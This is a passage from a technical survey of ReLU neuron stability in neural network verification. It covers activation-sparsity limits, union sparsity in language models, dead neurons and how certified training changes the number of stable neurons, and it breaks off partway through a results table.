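Even when the margins are too small to guarantee stability, a network can have a limit on how many neurons are active at any one input. In the polygon example, at most two neurons were active at any input, and none were stable. *Learning Neural Networks with Sparse Activations* (Awasthi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with at most k active neurons on every input that can occur in the data. It contrasts these with networks that have dead neurons, which are never active and can be deleted.

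One of their examples looks up an entry in a table. The input consists of an address with m bits and a table with 2ᵐ bits, where every bit is −1 or 1. The network has one neuron for each possible address α, with the pre-activation

z_α = α · (address) − m + 1/2 + (table bit at α)/2.

If the address equals α, the product is m, so z_α is 1 or 0, depending on the table bit. Each wrong bit in the address lowers the product by 2, which makes z_α at most −1. So at most one neuron is active on each input, but deleting any neuron would change the function.

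Awasthi and colleagues use inputs of −1 and 1 because they expect such guarantees to be harder to obtain on continuous inputs. With normally distributed inputs, for instance, the biases would probably have to be very large. A bounded region is easier. The lookup network keeps its guarantee even if every input can take any value between −1 and 1. Two different addresses disagree in at least one bit, which cancels when one adds the two pre-activations, so their sum is at most

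2(m − 1) − 2m + 1 + 1 = 0.

The two neurons therefore can't both be active at once. But each can be active at its own address and inactive at others, so neither is stable over this region.

If at most k of n neurons can be active together, the number of activation patterns is at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. For n = 20 and k = 2 this is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, compared with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 without the limit. The polygon has only 41 patterns, since only neighbors can be active together.

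In larger layers, the limit still leaves far too many patterns to list. With 5,632 neurons, of which at most 30 can be active, there are about 10⁸⁰ patterns, compared with 10¹⁶⁹⁵ without the limit. But a solver doesn't need to list them. It can add the inequality

a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ k

to the mixed-integer encoding, where aᵢ is the binary variable of neuron i. Once a branch has k active neurons, all the others must be inactive.

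The inequality can also help before any split. In the layer of 784 neurons with signs from a Hadamard matrix, every pre-activation is −2 at the central image and lies between −5.92 and 1.92 over the ball. At that image, the usual relaxation sets each aᵢ to 0.5 and lets each neuron output up to 0.96, so the outputs can sum to as much as 753. The true sum is 0 at the center and at most 1.92 anywhere in the ball. Since each output is at most 1.92 · aᵢ, adding the inequality with k = 1 limits the sum to 1.92. The solver then finds the exact maximum without a split, although all 784 neurons are unstable.

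The limit must be proved for the whole region, because a false inequality could make the solver discard a real counterexample. Proving it directly means maximizing the number of active neurons, a mixed-integer problem with the same binary variables that the limit was meant to make easier to handle. Checking pairs is simpler, since in the first layer one linear program can determine whether two given neurons can both be active. The Hadamard layer has 306,936 pairs, but only adding aᵢ + aⱼ ≤ 1 for each of them doesn't help at the central image, because setting every aᵢ to 0.5 satisfies all of these inequalities. The solver has to merge them into a single inequality for the layer.

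A designer can also build the limit into the network by keeping only the K largest activations in each layer, as in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021). The number of active neurons then needs no proof, but a neuron's output drops abruptly to zero when another neuron displaces it from the K largest. The relevant margin becomes the gap between the K-th largest value and the next, and the verifier has to encode the comparisons between neurons.

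### Verifiers that use relations between neurons

Existing verifiers mostly look for relations between particular neurons rather than a limit on a whole layer. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) gives an example in which a max-pooling node outputs the larger of two ReLU outputs. If that output must be positive and one of the ReLUs is inactive, the other must be active. The solver can fix the other ReLU's phase by passing bounds through the network, without a split.

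*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) uses such dependencies to prune the search tree of a mixed-integer solver. In the example of ten neurons that switch on one after another as x rises from 0 to 1, neuron i must be active whenever neuron i + 1 is, so aᵢ₊₁ ≤ aᵢ. The nine inequalities of this form rule out every activation pattern except the 11 that occur. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) represents implications of this kind as a graph between unstable neurons. The graph also includes the contrapositive of each implication, which in this example is that if neuron i is inactive, so is neuron i + 1.

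Other relations involve the neurons' outputs as well as their phases. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) adds linear inequalities that constrain several neurons in a layer jointly, because relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight the bounds can get. In the earlier example with two unstable copies of the same value, a joint constraint that makes their outputs equal would prove the last neuron stable.

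Only slower solvers could use inequalities like these until *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced the first bound-propagation method that accepts arbitrary linear inequalities. The method took its inequalities from a mixed-integer solver. A fast verifier could use a proved limit on the number of active neurons in the same way.

Solvers also learn relations during search, such as the inequality a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 that Zhou and colleagues derive from a finished subproblem. Unlike the relations above, such an inequality may be false for some inputs in the region, because the solver has shown only that any counterexample must satisfy it.

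A learned inequality therefore depends on the property as well as the region. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, prove that a solver can reuse it for another question about the same network if the new region lies inside the old one and every output that violates the new property also violates the old one. This helps when searching for the largest ball in which a classifier is robust, because the solver can reuse inequalities from a larger ball in a smaller one. In their tests, reuse made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. A limit on the number of active neurons would be easier to reuse because it does not depend on the property. Once proved for a ball, it holds for every question about that ball or any region inside it.

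## Measurements of how the set of zero neurons changes

The number of zeros can stay almost constant while the neurons that produce them change. Zhu and colleagues reported batch averages for Nemotron-H that hardly varied, but these averages do not show whether the same neurons output zero each time. Finding that out requires comparing activation patterns. Engineers compare them to learn how many neurons a processor can skip for a whole batch of tokens. The share of neurons that are zero on every token in a batch is called the batch's union sparsity.

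### Tokens from the same text

Mirzadeh and colleagues computed, after each token of a text, the share of neurons that had output zero on every token so far, which they called aggregated sparsity. This share cannot rise, because a neuron that has been active once is no longer counted. In OPT 6.7B, about half the neurons on average had output zero on all of the first 150 tokens of a Wikipedia text.

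About 97% of this model's neurons output zero on a single token. If the zeros fell on neurons at random, independently for each token, the share still unused after 150 tokens would be

0.97¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01.

The model therefore reuses many of the same neurons, but the share not yet used falls from 97% to about 50% over a few paragraphs of text.

The comparison with 1% is slightly unfair because the 97% sparsity is an average over layers. If zeros fell at random, a layer with 99.5% zeros would still have 47% of its neurons unused after 150 tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each of two layers with a random prediction based on that layer's own sparsity. In both layers, more neurons stayed unused than predicted.

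They also tested whether the model could predict text well using only neurons it had already used. After reading 128 tokens, the model alternated between loading weights normally and using only the weights already loaded. Its perplexity rose only slightly, whereas using a random selection of neurons raised it noticeably. This is good evidence of reuse, but it doesn't show that the omitted neurons were inactive. Some may have been active with little effect on the prediction, and a verifier has to account for those too.

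Reuse also helps with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. With 16 proposed tokens, skipping the unused neurons made decoding 1.27 times as fast, whereas random zeros would have made it 1.20 times as fast. With 64 tokens, the speedup was about 1.14, and random zeros would have given almost none.

Part of the overlap probably comes from the shared context. *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains* (2025) replaced the first 512 tokens of one text with the beginning of another, and the activation pattern became more like that of the second text. A neuron's phase on a token can therefore depend on earlier tokens, so if an input region allows an early word to change, that change may also affect neurons at later positions.

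Another part of the overlap could come from neurons that are rarely active in any text. Suppose half the neurons in a layer are each active on 0.05% of tokens, independently, and the other half on about 6%. After 150 tokens, 46% of all neurons would be unused. If the rare half were never active, the figure would be 50%, and the difference would be hard to measure. After 10,000 tokens, the unused share would be 0.3% if the rare half were active on 0.05% of tokens, and still 50% if they were never active.

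### Tokens from different texts

A server usually processes requests from many users at once, so the tokens in a batch come from unrelated texts. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured union sparsity for such batches in OPT-175B and found that the number of active neurons grew more slowly than the batch size. The paper takes this as a sign that some neurons are used much more often than others.

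Slower growth alone is weak evidence that inputs share neurons, because the union would grow more slowly than the number of inputs even if each input activated a random 5% of the neurons. After 32 inputs, it would contain 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, of them. The measured union has to be smaller than this to show that inputs share more neurons than they would by chance. Liu and colleagues also suggest putting similar inputs into the same batch to keep more neurons unused, which would help only if similar inputs activate many of the same neurons.

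*Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) measured the union separately for each layer. In OPT-66B, the early layers kept many unused neurons even in large batches, while the union grew much larger in deeper layers. This is partly because fewer than 1% of the neurons in the early layers were active on an average token. Even if each token activated an independent random 1% of a layer's neurons, a batch of 64 tokens would activate only 47% of them.

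Shrestha and colleagues also tested versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had converted to ReLU. These models lost their union sparsity much faster than the OPT models as the batch grew. The plain ReLU version showed no clear pattern across layers. The ProSparse version had more zeros in its deeper layers, but the amount varied widely. The group suggests that the short fine-tuning after conversion did not produce the stable patterns that OPT developed over its full training.

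The lower starting sparsity would account for much of the difference anyway. If the zeros were random for each token, a model with 97% sparsity would have 78% of its neurons unused after eight tokens. A model with 66% sparsity, which Song, Han and colleagues found for LLaMA2-7B with plain ReLU, would have 4%. At 89%, close to the sparsity of their final ProSparse model, it would be 39%. Separating the effect of training from that of the starting level would require comparing each model with its own random prediction.

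Such a comparison is possible for a model that uses thresholds instead of ReLU. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) reports how much of the weight matrices Llama-3.1-8B needs when a threshold removes about half the values for each sequence. The measurements used 64 Wikipedia passages in batches of different sizes.

| Sequences in the batch | Weights needed by at least one | Prediction for independent sets |
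|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 77% |
| 4 | 92% | 95% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 16 | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

The measured values are only slightly below the prediction, so these sequences shared few zeros beyond what chance would produce. The zeros come from a threshold rather than from inactive ReLU neurons, so the result may not apply to OPT. But it shows that half the values can be zero on each input while almost none are zero on all 16 inputs.

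### From union sparsity to unstable neurons

Union sparsity gives a much better lower limit on the number of unstable neurons than the sparsity of single inputs does. If the region contains every input in the batch, the share of stably inactive neurons is at most the union sparsity, which can therefore replace min S in the earlier inequality:

share of unstable neurons ≥ max S − union sparsity.

The union sparsity is never larger than the sparsity of any single input in the batch, so this limit is at least as high as one found by comparing only the sparsity of those inputs. As before, the limit excludes inputs where a pre-activation is exactly 0. Since max S is at least the average sparsity, one can use the average when the maximum is unknown.

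For OPT 6.7B, the limit is about 97% − 50% = 47%, so nearly half the neurons must be unstable over any region that contains the layer inputs from those 150 tokens. The same calculation works for each layer of the small ReLU transformer that Wild and Anderson trained. Each of its six layers has 32,768 neurons, and a batch contains 16 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Layer | Active on an average token | Active somewhere in a text | Active somewhere in a batch | Unstable, at least |
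|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 83.5% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 92.6% |

The first and last layers have similar average sparsity on a single token, at 95.9% and 97.0%. But over a region that contains the whole batch, at least 92.6% of the last layer's neurons are unstable, while up to 86.7% of the first layer's could be stably inactive.

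In the first layer, a small set of neurons is active repeatedly over a text, whereas the last layer has many neurons that are each active on very few tokens. Among the first-layer neurons that were active at least once in a text, the median neuron was active on 13.5% of its tokens, and the most active tenth were each active on at least 94.6%. In the last layer, the median was 0.6%, or about three tokens out of 512.

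These limits apply to large regions. Sixteen unrelated texts produce very different vectors, but a verifier would more likely be used on one text and its close variants. Many more neurons could be stable over that smaller region, so the measurements do not rule out that most zero neurons stay at zero near a single input.

### Small changes to one image

Image classifiers provide evidence about such small regions. Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020), in *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, looked for slightly altered images that make a network produce fewer zeros without changing its answer. They were concerned that such images could slow down hardware that skips zeros. They tested four ReLU networks: one for MNIST digits, two for the small color photographs of CIFAR-10, and VGG16, a large network for ImageNet photographs. On ordinary images, between 48% and 74% of the activations were zero.

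With pixel values between 0 and 1, the limit on the ordinary (ℓ2) length of the change was 0.9 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. VGG16 takes 150,528 numbers per image as input, so a change of length 0.8 spread evenly over them would alter each by about 0.002, or about half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Within these limits, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.16 to 1.52, with an average of 1.25. When the changes could be any size that kept the pixel values valid, the factor was 1.55 to 1.82.

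The inequality from counting zeros turns these factors into a minimum number of unstable neurons. The weakest possible combination is the lowest starting sparsity, 48%, with the smallest reduction, 1.16. Sparsity then falls to 48/1.16 = 41.4%, so

max S − min S ≥ 48% − 41.4% = 6.6%.

In a network with 100,000 neurons, at least 6,600 would have changed phase within the ball. The true number is probably higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With a starting share of 60% and the average factor of 1.25, at least 12% of neurons would have changed phase.

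The calculation is approximate because Krithivasan and colleagues count zeros in the inputs of each layer, which for the first layer are the pixels. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black, so some of the lost zeros there may be pixels that turned slightly gray. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images contain almost no zeros, so the other three networks don't have this problem. Some layer inputs also come from max-pooling, where one zero means that several neurons are inactive. The share of neurons that changed phase may therefore differ somewhat from the share of zeros that disappeared.

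Many neurons can change phase without changing the classifier's answer, as happened in the first layer of one CIFAR-10 network. The distribution of pre-activations moved slightly to the right, so many values went from just below zero to just above it. Each newly active neuron then had a small output and little effect on later layers. This fits the margin condition, under which the neurons closest to zero are the first to change phase.

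A test on ordinary images would have missed most of the drop in sparsity that altered images can cause. Sparsity in one of the CIFAR-10 networks varied by only about 6% across 500 photographs. Krithivasan and colleagues found that the lowest sparsity on altered images was 1.58 to 1.78 times lower than the lowest on the originals, though factors this large probably come from the changes made without a size limit.

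### Entirely different images

In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) found that images with large areas of a single color activate unusually many neurons. A convolution filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge, so its outputs across a single-color area are close to zero. Batch normalization then shifts all these outputs by the same constant. In the networks they studied, the shift more often left the values slightly above zero than below it, so a whole group of neurons stayed nonzero after ReLU.

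The share of active neurons was measured in seven ImageNet classifiers. In ResNet-18, it was 59.2% on ordinary photographs, 49.5% on random noise and 71.0% on nearly uniform images. The 100 photographs with the highest values averaged 68.0%, so real photographs can also activate many neurons.

These measurements give a lower bound on the share of neurons that are unstable over the set of all possible images, which is the region that matters for compressing a network without changing its function. In ResNet-18, at least 71.0% − 49.5% = 21.5% of the neurons must be unstable over that set. The same calculation gives at least 7% for each of the other six classifiers. The measurements don't show what happens in a small ball, because they compare different images rather than small changes to one image.

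*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that one later study could not reproduce the original results and measured an increase in energy use of at most about 3% on image classifiers. Müller and Quiring, however, came close to the originally reported shares of active neurons when they repeated the experiments. Energy use is a poor measure of stability because it also depends on how well the hardware exploits zeros. A neuron that changes phase may add almost nothing to energy use but still need a binary variable.

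The survey also reports that such inputs often increase the energy use and response time of language models about 30-fold. Losing every zero in OPT 6.7B would raise the computation per token only about 1.5-fold, so lost zeros cannot explain most of that increase. Longer outputs are a more likely cause. None of these studies measures how far a small, bounded change to one input can reduce the sparsity of a ReLU language model, so the image results are the closest evidence available.

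### Dead neurons

Some neurons in language models never seem to activate. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran OPT models of several sizes on more than 20 million tokens from sources that included Wikipedia, court documents, medical abstracts and computer code. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were what the paper calls "dead", meaning they output zero on every token. Larger models had more dead neurons, and nearly all were in the first half of the network.

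A verifier could remove a neuron that is stably inactive. Sampling can't prove that a neuron is stably inactive, however many times it outputs zero, because an input outside the sample might activate it.

A sample of tokens can give an upper bound on how often a dead neuron is active on similar text. If a neuron is active with probability p on each of n independent tokens, the chance of never seeing it active is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. For 20 million tokens, 3/n is 1.5 in ten million. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the real bound is looser. More importantly, the bound applies to text drawn from the same sources, not to every input in a region. The earlier neuron with 784 inputs was unstable even though random sampling would almost certainly never have found it active.

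Voita and colleagues leave open whether their dead neurons can never be active or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. The second explanation is plausible because other neurons in the same layers respond to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of these neurons. One responds to "weather" and its capitalized forms. It would look dead in a collection of text that never mentioned the weather, but replacing one word would be enough to activate it. Some neurons are active only at the first few positions of a text, so they would also look dead in a sample that skipped those positions.

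Shrestha and colleagues reached a different conclusion about OPT. When they combined 10,000 samples, nearly every neuron in the early layers was active at least once, so they conclude that the neurons there are not dead. This is hard to reconcile with the 70% figure if both results concern the same model, because Voita and colleagues used far more text, which should have activated more neurons. Model size may explain the difference, since the smaller OPT models have fewer dead neurons. A count of dead neurons from one model or sample therefore does not reliably predict the count from another.

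A neuron can also be inactive for part of training and then become active again. In Wild and Anderson's last layer, 12.2% of the neurons were inactive throughout the first batch but active by the end of training. Inactivity was more permanent later in training. After 50,000 of a million training steps, Wild and Anderson took the neurons that were inactive throughout one batch, about 30% of the total, and forced them to output zero for the rest of training. The model became just as accurate as without this restriction, but doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons ruined its performance.

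This is strong evidence that the model did not need those neurons, but not that they would have stayed at zero on every input. The restriction guarantees that they stay at zero, but only in the altered network. The same limit applies to the rarely active neurons that Xiao and colleagues replaced with constants.

*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) calls neurons "dead" when they receive persistently weak training signals and small updates, rather than when they output zero. It traces the problem to Muon, a popular algorithm for updating weights, which can give some neurons much smaller updates than others. It reports such neurons in several published models, mostly in the early layers. The gated blocks it analyzes use SiLU, which almost never outputs exactly zero, so a neuron can be dead in this sense without having an inactive phase.

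### What would prove that a dead neuron is inactive

For an OPT model, one can sometimes prove that a neuron is inactive on every possible text, without examining the rest of the network. The layer normalization before the feed-forward block produces a vector n whose length is at most √d, where d is the number of entries. Fixed scales and shifts follow, which one can absorb into the neuron's weights and bias. If v and c are the resulting weights and bias, the pre-activation is v·n + c. By the same argument as for an ℓ2 ball, it can never exceed

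√d · ‖v‖₂ + c.

The neuron is therefore stably inactive over all inputs if c ≤ −√d · ‖v‖₂.

This test needs only the weights, but it is very strict. In OPT-66B, d is 9,216, so √d is 96 and the bias would have to be at least 96 times as large as the length of the weight vector. For a vector n in a random direction, v·n has a standard deviation of about ‖v‖₂, so a neuron with c = −10‖v‖₂ would almost never be active on random vectors but would still fail the test by a wide margin. A neuron that fails may even be inactive on every input, because the earlier layers may never produce a vector that would activate it. Proving this would require analyzing those layers, including their attention.

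These studies count zeros on single tokens, in batches or over large collections of text. None of them counts the stable and unstable neurons in a transformer converted to ReLU. The margin condition would make that count easy for one feed-forward block and a small ℓ2 ball around its input vector. Counting over a region of texts is much harder, because the verifier would first need to bound the set of vectors that can reach the block.

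## How training changes the number of stable neurons

Researchers have counted stable neurons in image classifiers, but this count is missing for transformers converted to ReLU. The share of neurons they could prove stable ranges from under 5% to over 99%. Much of this variation comes from how they trained the networks, but the size of the input region and the method of computing bounds also affect the count.

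### Ordinary training

Ordinary training reduces a network's error on the training images without accounting for the balls around them. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 95% of the neurons in a classifier trained this way were unstable. The paper gives no radius or bounding method alongside this figure, which could depend heavily on both.

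Interval arithmetic gives especially loose bounds on networks not trained for it. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated how quickly the intervals widen in a network with random initial weights. If each neuron has n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the average width grows by a factor of nm/2 per layer. The 2 accounts for ReLU, which removes half of the width on average. With one standard initialization, the factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Almost all neurons therefore count as unstable at the start of training.

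*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this looseness by tightness, the true width of an output's range divided by the width that interval arithmetic gives. For example, suppose two stably active neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = h₁ + h₂. Then z = 2x₁, so if each input can move by ε, z can move by 2ε. Interval arithmetic bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, so x₂ does not cancel and the bound allows z to move by 4ε, which gives a tightness of 0.5.

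Mao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples with ε = 2/255. For balls so small that no neuron changes phase inside them, they found a tightness of 0.001, which means the intervals were 1,000 times too wide. Intervals that wide would make many stable neurons look unstable, so if the 95% figure comes from interval arithmetic, the true share of unstable neurons could be much lower.

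### Adversarial and certified training

Adversarial training searches the ball around each training image for an altered image with a high loss and trains the network on it. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball, which it computes using the same kinds of bounds as an incomplete verifier.

Tjeng et al. and Xiao et al. counted stable neurons in MNIST networks with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs, so their results are directly comparable. Both used linear programs to compute the bounds. The radius in each row below is the one at which the network was meant to be robust.

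| Training | ε | Stably active | Stably inactive | Not proved stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | not given | not given | 31.6% |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on weights | 0.1 | 70.4% | 18.2% | 11.4% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 32.3% | 65.2% | 2.5% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 66.7% | 30.9% | 2.4% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 83.1% | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 3.6% |

The first row comes from Xiao and colleagues, who counted over only 100 test images. The others come from Tjeng and colleagues.

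These counts also determine the activation sparsity almost exactly, because only the few unstable neurons can switch between active and inactive within the ball (ignoring pre-activations of exactly 0). The network certified for ε = 0.1 therefore has between 65.2% and 67.7% zeros on average, while the one certified for ε = 0.4 has between 5.8% and 9.4%, although over 96% of neurons are stable in both.

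The change from mostly inactive to mostly active neurons might not be due to ε alone. Tjeng and colleagues took the first certified network from the developers of the training method and trained the other three themselves, so other settings may have differed. The network for ε = 0.4 is also a poor classifier, with a test error of 26.13%, compared with 1.89% at ε = 0.1. But a larger network without these complications also has mostly active neurons. It has 48,064 ReLUs, and its developers trained it for ε = 0.1, with a test error of 1.19%. About 63% of its neurons are stably active, 37% are stably inactive and only 0.6% are not provably stable.

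This training produces both always-active and always-inactive neurons because of the relaxed encoding. When a neuron is unstable, the encoding allows outputs higher than the ReLU's true output, but it is exact for stable neurons of either kind. Training can therefore lower its upper bound on the worst-case loss by moving a neuron's whole pre-activation range to either side of zero.

Certified training does not always have this effect. One network in the same tests, with 500 neurons, was trained using a semidefinite relaxation, a different way of bounding the loss. At ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues could not prove stability for 59.5% of its neurons. Their verifier averaged 312 seconds per image and timed out on 16% of them.

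The number of unstable neurons also depends on the data. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. They added up the unstable neurons over all rounds of training and found more when the balls around the points were larger or the spheres were closer together. They explain that the network then needs more linear pieces to separate the classes, and more of the boundaries between pieces run close to the training points. This evidence is correlational, since they could not change the number of unstable neurons while keeping everything else fixed.

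### Why interval-bound training produces zeros

Lyu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2.2/255 using interval-bound training, which is certified training with interval arithmetic. When they counted with interval bounds at ε = 2/255, most neurons were stably inactive. They call such neurons "dead", which here means inactive throughout the ball around an image, not zero on a large sample of text.

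The reason is that an inactive neuron passes on no uncertainty at all. Suppose three neurons have pre-activation ranges of equal width:

| Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU | Width after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |

Under interval arithmetic, each later layer adds up the widths of its input ranges, so a wide range after ReLU loosens the final bounds and raises the training loss. A stably active neuron is easy for a linear program to handle, but interval arithmetic gives it a wider output range than an unstable neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that training tends to push neurons into the inactive phase.

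*Certified Training* (2022) describes the same effect for a whole layer. When the ranges are very narrow, almost every neuron is stable, and ReLU multiplies the average width by the share of active neurons. If 30% of neurons are active in each of three layers and the weights don't change the average width, 2.7% of the width (0.3³) remains after the third layer. With 50% active, 12.5% would remain. When the ranges are extremely wide, all neurons are unstable and ReLU halves the average width.

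Few neurons remain unstable after such training. Mao and colleagues, citing *Certified Training*, report that about 1% are unstable for the networks and radii common in this research. This figure does not apply to ordinarily trained networks or to much larger balls.

In these networks, many zeros and many stable neurons occur together because the training loss depends on the upper bound u over the whole ball. Once u is at or below 0, the neuron outputs zero throughout the ball, and the interval calculation proves this. If u is still positive, a zero at the center of the ball does not lower the loss in the same way.

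### When there are too many inactive neurons

If a neuron is inactive over the ball around an image, neither the ordinary loss nor the interval loss on that image produces a gradient for its incoming weights, so it may stay inactive for the rest of training. Lyu and colleagues also argue that a network with few active neurons is less expressive.

Shi and colleagues tried to reduce the number of inactive neurons by adding batch normalization to every layer, which moves the centers of the ranges toward zero before a further adjustment. They also added a penalty early in training. One part of the penalty sums the centers of the stably active ranges and the centers of the stably inactive ranges, then compares the sizes of the two totals, ignoring sign. If the active centers are 1 and 2 and the inactive ones are −4 and −5, the totals are 3 and 9. Their ratio is 1/3, which is below a tolerance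 of 1/2, so the layer incurs a penalty. Another part compares how much the two groups contribute to the variance.

Batch normalization and the balancing penalty both improved results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Adding batch normalization to every layer lowered the verified error, the share of test images for which the verifier cannot guarantee the right answer, from 69.43% to 67.01%. With all the other improvements in place, the balancing penalty lowered the verified error from 66.74% to 65.58% and the ordinary test error from 53.08% to 51.72%. Some of the zero activations produced by plain interval-bound training were unnecessary, and some probably made the network worse.

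Lyu and colleagues changed the activation function instead. Their function has a small slope below 0, equals its input z between 0 and a trainable point r, and stays at r above that point. A neuron can stop uncertainty from spreading by staying either below 0 or above r. With r = 2, for example, a pre-activation between 3 and 5 always gives 2. In their trained network, many neurons stayed above r. A verifier can handle these neurons as easily as inactive ones, but they don't output zeros.

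In one version, the slope below 0 shrank to zero during training. This version had a verified error of 47.84% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 53.77% for a ReLU network with the same shrinking slope. However, encoding the new function exactly is more complicated because it has three pieces instead of two.

### The price of tight intervals

Mao and colleagues determined when interval bounds are exact in a network with two linear layers. For each input and output, all the paths between them must have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. In the earlier example, x₂ reaches z along one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1, so the condition fails. When the condition holds for a d × d table of combined weights with no zeros, the signs in one row and one column determine the rest. With d = 100, 199 of the 10,000 signs can be chosen freely.

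Such a strong restriction lowers accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 architecture at ε = 2/255, interval-bound training gave a tightness of 0.803, a test accuracy of 63.0% and a certified accuracy of 51.3%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. IBP-R, which uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty, had a tightness of just 0.033 but a test accuracy of 78.2% and a certified accuracy of 62.0%. At ε = 8/255, interval-bound training had the higher certified accuracy, at 31.0% compared with 27.9% for IBP-R.

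*Certified Training* presents a compromise called SABR, which computes intervals during training for a smaller box inside the ball, chosen by an adversarial search. The resulting loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so a verifier has to check the full ball afterward. At ε = 2/255, a network trained with SABR had an accuracy of 75.6% and a certified accuracy of 57.7%. A network can therefore be provably robust even when interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for it, if the final verifier uses tighter ones.

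### A penalty on instability

Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards stability directly. A neuron is stable when its bounds l and u have the same sign, which makes their product positive. A function that jumped from one value to another when the sign changed would give training no gradient, so they used a smooth one:

RS loss = −tanh(1 + u·l).

Tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so the RS loss is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and close to 1 for a very unstable one. A penalty on activations, like the one Song, Han and colleagues used for language models, adds up the neurons' outputs on each training input. The two penalties affect the following neurons very differently.

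| Bounds l and u | State over the ball | RS loss | Output at the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and −1 | stably inactive | −1.00 | 0 |
| −1.5 and 0.5 | unstable | −0.24 | 0 |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | unstable | −0.24 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | stably active | −1.00 | 2 |

The activation penalty is highest for the stably active neuron. The penalty is zero for the neuron with bounds −1.5 and 0.5, because that neuron already outputs zero at the center, so the penalty does not push it further from its phase change.

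The RS loss does. Its derivatives are

−l(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)) with respect to u, and −u(1 − tanh²(1 + u·l)) with respect to l.

The RS loss pushes a neuron toward whichever stable phase is closer. For lower and upper bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, the derivatives of the loss are about 1.41 with respect to the upper bound and −0.47 with respect to the lower bound. Gradient descent therefore pushes the upper bound down three times as strongly as it pushes the lower bound up, which moves the neuron toward the inactive phase. For bounds of −0.5 and 1.5, the stronger push is upward, toward the active phase.

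An activation penalty can even move that last neuron further from stability. The penalty pushes the neuron's output at the center of the region from 0.5 toward 0. If the output reaches 0 and the width of the pre-activation range stays the same, the bounds become −1 and 1, and the RS loss rises from −0.24 to 0. The neuron then outputs zero on the training input, but its pre-activation is exactly at the point where the ReLU switches between inactive and active. In real training, the penalty may also shrink the weights, which would narrow the range and help stability.

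The RS loss does little for the most unstable neurons. With bounds of −5 and 5, for example, tanh is so flat that the gradient is practically zero. With bounds of −0.1 and 0.1, the loss is low, at −0.76, even though the neuron still needs a binary variable. Xiao and colleagues also had to compute the bounds with interval arithmetic during training, because linear programs would have been too slow. Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds, so some of the neurons they penalized were already stable.

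A more recent method, neuron behavior consistency, rewards neurons for keeping the same phase on different inputs from one ball. Like the RS loss, it does not favor inactive neurons over active ones. But comparing individual inputs does not bound a neuron's values over the whole ball, so a neuron can keep the same phase on every pair compared in training and still change phase elsewhere. The choice of inputs matters because random changes to an image can miss an instability that a search for the worst change would find.

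### What each change contributed

Xiao and colleagues applied several techniques one after another to the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The table shows per-image averages after each step. Build time is mostly spent computing bounds, and solve time is spent on the remaining mixed-integer problem.

| Step added | Not proved stable | Build time | Solve time | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
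| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 650.93 s | 2,970.43 s | 19.00% |
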